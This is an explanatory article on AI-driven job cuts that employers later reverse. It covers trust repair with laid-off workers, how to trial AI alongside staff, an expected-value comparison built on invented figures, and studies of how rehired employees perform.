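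*The Generative Mechanism of Boomerang Intention* (Tian, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) looked directly at the wish to return, surveying 202 Chinese employees at two points in time. Those who felt that a former employer had violated their psychological contract identified with it less, which made them less interested in going back.

A written guarantee is useful here because a worker who doubts the employer's word can still rely on a clause that a court would enforce. SmarterArticles likewise describes the demand for guarantees as a way to turn an unwritten understanding into a legal obligation.

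The evidence for apologies is weaker. Achnak, Schippers and Vantilborgh (2021), in *To deny, to justify, or to apologize*, ran an experiment with 105 psychology students in Belgium. The researchers promised most of them money for solving number puzzles, then announced halfway through that they wouldn't pay. The students' heart rates rose briefly, but they didn't report feeling more stressed. Some then received an apology, and others a denial, an excuse or no explanation. None of these responses had a significant effect on recovery from stress. But only 17 students received the apology, and losing a few euros in a laboratory is very different from losing a job. The experiment measured stress rather than trust, which an apology could still help to restore.

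The form of an apology may also matter. *Verbal or Written?*, a study of trust repair that mainly advises businesses on dealing with customers, recommends a spoken apology after a failure of competence and a written one after a failure of integrity. If the same applies to employers, a manager who honestly overestimated the software could apologize in conversation, but one who used AI as an excuse for a job cut made for other reasons should apologize in writing.

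When Syndio restored Vidales's account, the company's restructuring announcement was still in the inbox. Vidales told Colacurcio that the announcement had felt impersonal and wondered why the company hadn't said something kind about the people who were leaving. A worker who wants such an acknowledgment can ask the manager why the company made the cut and what it would do differently now. The answer may also help the worker judge how likely another dismissal is.

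## How an employer can judge a job cut before making it

Lucy Beaumont of SHL thinks companies make AI job cuts in the wrong order, automating a role before they have assessed the person doing it. In remarks that Tilo quotes, Beaumont blames a "visibility problem", meaning that most companies can't reliably tell what their workers can do, so they guess which work to automate. SHL recommends assessing staff first, using the kind of tests it sells.

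Many employers probably cut jobs they don't understand, but it is much less certain that testing the people in those jobs would have changed their decisions.

### What employers overlook

The overlooked work that Betsy Summers of Forrester described to Bussewitz also includes sensing other people's moods and making an extra effort when something matters. A billing clerk may notice that a longtime customer sounds upset about an invoice and warn the sales team before the customer leaves. Software that produced correct invoices would do everything in the clerk's job description, but the company would still lose the customer.

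Nita Chhinzer of the University of Guelph, who blames outdated job descriptions, told Canadian HR Reporter that half of job performance is "contextual", meaning things like communicating and working in a team rather than completing assigned tasks. The share must vary widely between, say, a data-entry clerk and a project manager, but an employer that compares AI only with a list of tasks could be leaving out a large part of the job.

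Performance reviews don't fill the gap. Chhinzer says managers inflate them, either to make themselves look good or to protect their teams.

Sellers of AI tools had also promised production gains of 20% to 30%, according to Chhinzer, and employers cut jobs expecting those gains. Some later found that the tools were expensive and that people still had to check the output.

Savings targets make premature job cuts more likely. SmarterArticles cites Gartner analyst Tori Paulman, who said that more than half of Gartner's enterprise clients had received a savings target to meet through AI. A manager who has to save $2 million by December will look for jobs to cut even if the software isn't ready, and better information about the staff won't remove the target.

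### Would assessing staff have helped?

SHL's survey can't show whether assessing staff before automating prevents bad job cuts, because SHL asked workers what had happened to them and what they wanted. A researcher could test this by comparing employers that assessed their staff before automating with employers that didn't, and counting how many jobs each group later restored. Even that comparison could mislead, since a company careful enough to assess its staff is probably careful about choosing software too. Most workers surveyed said they would willingly take a skills assessment, but that isn't evidence that assessments work.

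Some employers think better information would have helped them. People Matters, a human resources news site, describes a study in which 40.6% of respondents said better data on employees' skills would have let them make better-informed plans. One in three said testing restructuring scenarios beforehand would have changed their approach. They formed these opinions in hindsight, and people who regret a decision often wish they had known more.

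According to Gartner's July survey of heads of HR, organizations with effective workforce planning were 1.4 times more likely to exceed their revenue goals and 1.5 times more likely to exceed their cost goals. But only about 56 organizations were in the effective group, and the planning may not have caused the results, since profitable companies can afford better planning. The comparison also covers planning in general, which involves much more than testing employees.

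A more basic problem with SHL's remedy is that testing the worker doesn't measure what the AI can do. SHL tells HR leaders that readiness for AI depends on AI literacy, analytical ability, continuous learning and a willingness to promote AI, and that assessing these helps employers avoid "expensive false starts". If the billing clerk gets an excellent score on all four, the employer learns that the clerk is probably worth retraining, but still doesn't know whether the software can handle the billing.

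To decide whether to automate a job, an employer needs to study the work itself and try the software on it. Assessments of workers are more useful afterward, for deciding what to do with someone whose job has been partly taken over by software. An employer that knows a clerk is good at analyzing data, for example, may have another position to offer.

### Trying the AI alongside the worker

The employer can start by listing the work people actually do. The job description is a starting point, but a few weeks of notes will show more, especially if they include requests from colleagues. Brooks Holtom of Georgetown University told Bussewitz that organizations don't spend enough time up front understanding their workflows. Companies often have poor records of how they do even routine work like bookkeeping, so the person whose job is at risk may be the only one who fully knows how the work is done.

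A list also shows how much of the job the AI could take over. According to SHRM, average task automation in the United States rose over the past year, but the share of wage and salary jobs at high risk of displacement fell from 6% to 5.1%. Automating more tasks therefore doesn't necessarily put more jobs at risk. In another SHRM survey, employees who don't manage anyone said AI saved them four hours a week. Ten of them would save 40 hours, as much as a full-time job. But each would still have about 36 hours of other work, so the employer couldn't cut one job without reorganizing the other nine. Newer AI systems may save much more time, which is another reason to measure the savings directly.

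The next step is to run the AI alongside the worker on the same cases, with only the worker's answers going to customers. The trial should cover the busiest part of the month and plenty of difficult cases. Klarna, which went back to recruiting customer service agents, told Hong that it needed people "for complex, sensitive cases". A trial of simple questions would not have revealed that need.

A worker who expects to lose their job if the software succeeds can distort the trial, because they have little reason to help it and may leave before the trial ends. An employer can reduce this problem by explaining the trial's purpose and promising the worker another position or a payment for staying until the end. A conscientious worker can also make the software look better than it is by quietly correcting its mistakes.

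During the trial, the employer should measure the cost of errors as well as their number. In an invented example, the clerk makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 invoices, at an average cost of $50, and the AI makes 10, at an average cost of $400. The AI makes half as many mistakes, but they cost $4,000 in total, compared with $1,000 for the clerk's.

Serious errors may be too rare to show up in a trial. If the AI makes none in 500 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (3 ÷ 500, a standard approximation at the 95% confidence level). A company with 10,000 cases a year could face up to about 60 serious errors a year. A longer trial would narrow the range. The company could also keep sending the riskiest cases, such as invoices above $50,000, to a person.

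The employer also needs to record how long people spend checking the AI's work. Ten hours a week is a quarter of a full-time job, but the employer can easily leave that time out of the calculation if a supervisor already on salary does the checking.

The employer can decide after the trial, but it helps to set the standard before it begins, for example that errors must cost no more than they do now and checking must take less than five hours a week. Otherwise a manager with a savings target may accept whatever result the trial produces. Besides keeping or cutting the job, the employer could give the AI the simple cases and the worker other duties, or wait until someone leaves. If the AI fails, the employer can keep the test cases and run them again on the next version of the software.

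A trial says little about how much work there will be next year, and several employers restored jobs because demand had increased. Gartner's planning method covers this. Caitlyn McDonough, a Gartner analyst, shares Beaumont's view that companies decide in the wrong order, but begins with the work instead of the staff. The method has five phases:

1. Identify the capabilities that matter most to the company's strategy.
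2. Forecast how much work there will be.
3. Assess how much of it the future workforce and AI could do.
4. Measure the gaps and compare ways to fill them by cost, risk and speed.
5. Establish who decides which workforce investments get money first.

Gartner recommends piloting the method on one or two business capabilities before using it across a company. That pilot would test the planning method, so the employer would still need a separate trial of the AI. The method's five phases are also a lot of planning for a company considering cutting one job. A small business could get much of the benefit by estimating how many invoices it will send next year.

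### An illustrative example over three years

In an example with invented figures, a worker costs an employer $100,000 a year, including benefits. An AI system costs $30,000 a year, and the employer pays $25,000 in severance if it dismisses the worker. If the AI can't do the job, the employer finds out after a year, stops using it and restores the job. It then spends $20,000 on hiring and pays 15% more than before for the remaining two years. The failure also does $40,000 of damage, for example through lost customers.

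| Over three years | Cut works | Employer reverses the cut after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's cost saved, minus the cost of the AI | $210,000 | $70,000 |
| Severance | −$25,000 | −$25,000 |
| Hiring | $0 | −$20,000 |
| Higher pay for two years | $0 | −$30,000 |
| Damage | $0 | −$40,000 |
| **Total** | **$185,000** | **−$45,000** |

If the chance of a reversal is 30%, cutting the job at once is worth $116,000 on average (0.7 × $185,000 − 0.3 × $45,000).

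The employer could instead run the AI alongside the worker for six months, at a cost of $15,000. If the AI works, the employer cuts the job and saves $135,000 over the next two and a half years, after subtracting the cost of the trial. If the AI fails, the employer keeps the worker and has lost only the $15,000. With the same 30% chance of failure, the trial is worth $90,000 on average, or $26,000 less than cutting at once.

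In this case the employer does better by skipping the trial, even with a 30% chance of having to reverse the cut. If it made ten such cuts and three failed, it would lose $135,000 on the failures, gain $1,295,000 on the others and come out $1,160,000 ahead. Whether a single cut succeeds therefore doesn't prove whether it was a good bet, since good bets sometimes fail and reckless employers are often lucky.

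The result changes if a failure would be expensive. If a failure would do $300,000 of damage, for example because the AI sends hundreds of customers the wrong bills, cutting at once is worth only $38,000. The trial is still worth $90,000, because the employer discovers the problem before any customer does.

| Damage if the AI fails | Chance of failure | Cutting at once | Six-month trial first |
|---|---|---|---|
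| $40,000 | 30% | $116,000 | $90,000 |
| $40,000 | 70% | $24,000 | $30,000 |
| $300,000 | 10% | $136,000 | $120,000 |
| $300,000 | 30% | $38,000 | $90,000 |

At a 30% chance of failure, the two choices are equally good when the damage is about $127,000. An employer that can't estimate the damage precisely may still be able to tell whether it is above or below that figure. The estimate should include harm to the remaining workers' trust, which is hard to price and easy to leave out.

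The 30% is harder to judge. It is close to the share of employers in Robert Half's survey that had restored jobs, but that share would include an employer that restored only one job out of fifty. The chance of having to restore a particular job could be much lower, or much higher if nobody has tried the software on that kind of work.

Most of the trial's cost is the worker's pay for six more months when the AI turns out to work. A three-month trial that detected the same failures would be worth $109,750, only $6,250 less than cutting at once in the case with $40,000 of damage, and many employers would consider that a small price for protection against a larger loss. But a short trial could miss problems that appear only at the end of the year, and the calculation assumes that the trial detects every failure. If a six-month trial missed one failure in three, its value with $300,000 of damage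 would fall from $90,000 to about $60,000, which is still better than cutting at once.

The savings may also be smaller than they look. If someone on the same pay spends ten hours a week checking the AI, a successful cut is worth $110,000 instead of $185,000. If nobody checks the AI but its price doubles after the first year, the cut is worth $125,000. Gartner says the cost of AI is still rising, so an employer should ask the seller how long the price will last.

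These figures cover only the employer. A worker who takes a year to find another job could lose far more than $25,000. An employer that also counts the worker's loss will find the trial more attractive, since it avoids dismissing someone whose job the company still needs.

### How rehired employees perform

An employer that reverses a cut has to choose between asking the former worker back and hiring someone new. *In with the Old?* (Keller, Kehoe and colleagues, 2021) compared 2,053 rehired employees with 10,858 new hires at a large health care organization over eight years. The rehired employees performed better in their first job after returning. Their advantage was larger in jobs that required more coordination with colleagues, and in units likely to resist outsiders, such as those with long-serving managers.

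The rehired employees don't seem to have been more talented, since they had performed no better than other employees during their first period at the organization. Keller and colleagues attribute the rehired employees' advantage to knowing how the organization worked, including whom to ask for help and how to win support for an idea. This knowledge is close to the invisible work that Summers describes, and an employer could easily miss it when testing a worker's individual skills.

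A newcomer can take years to acquire this knowledge. Keller and colleagues cite earlier research in which people hired from outside needed two to three years to perform as well as people promoted from within. The $20,000 for hiring in the example above would not cover the lower performance during those years, so replacing a worker with an outsider could cost considerably more.

A study of store managers was less favorable to rehiring. In *Welcome Back?*, Arnold, Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2021) compared three groups of manager trainees at a large American retailer: 1,318 former employees it had rehired, 20,850 people hired from outside the company and 8,546 employees promoted from within. Supervisors rated each person's performance every year on a scale from 1 to 5.

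| Average rating | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehired | 3.17 | 3.24 | 3.34 | 3.24 |
| Promoted from within | 3.15 | 3.34 | 3.38 | 3.37 |
| Hired from outside | 3.13 | 3.32 | 3.39 | 3.36 |

Rehired managers and the others had about equal ratings in the first year, and then the others improved more. The gaps are small, and by the fourth year only 82 rehired managers still had ratings. People who returned had an average rating of 3.15 before they left and 3.19 after they came back, a difference small enough to be chance.

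Rehired managers were also more likely to leave than either of the other groups. They left at more than twice the rate of managers promoted from within, according to *Should You Rehire an Employee Who Left Your Company?* (2021), an article for employers by Arnold and colleagues. A company that pays 15% more to get someone back might therefore soon lose that person again.

It is doubtful how far this applies to AI rebounding, because most research on rehired employees concerns people who left by choice. Among the retailer's rehired managers whose first departure had a recorded reason, 95% had left voluntarily, for example to take another job or go back to school. Most of the other 5% had lost their jobs for reasons such as lateness or breaking company rules. Someone who has quit once may tend to change jobs often. A worker whose job the employer automated hasn't shown that tendency, but may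 have lost faith in the employer.

The closest evidence on people whose employers let them go comes from professional basketball. Arnold and colleagues cite a study of players who returned to a former NBA team, which found that they performed worse if the team had initiated the split than if the player had. This may not apply to workers replaced by AI, because athletes decline with age and a team usually lets a player go because of how he plays. An employer that replaces a worker with AI may have had no complaint about the worker.

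Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that their data didn't include layoffs, but still recommend rehiring laid-off employees who had performed well. That seems sensible when the job is much the same as before. If AI still does half the tasks and the returning worker will spend the day checking its output, good reviews from the old job are a weaker guide, and the employer may want to agree on a trial period with the worker.
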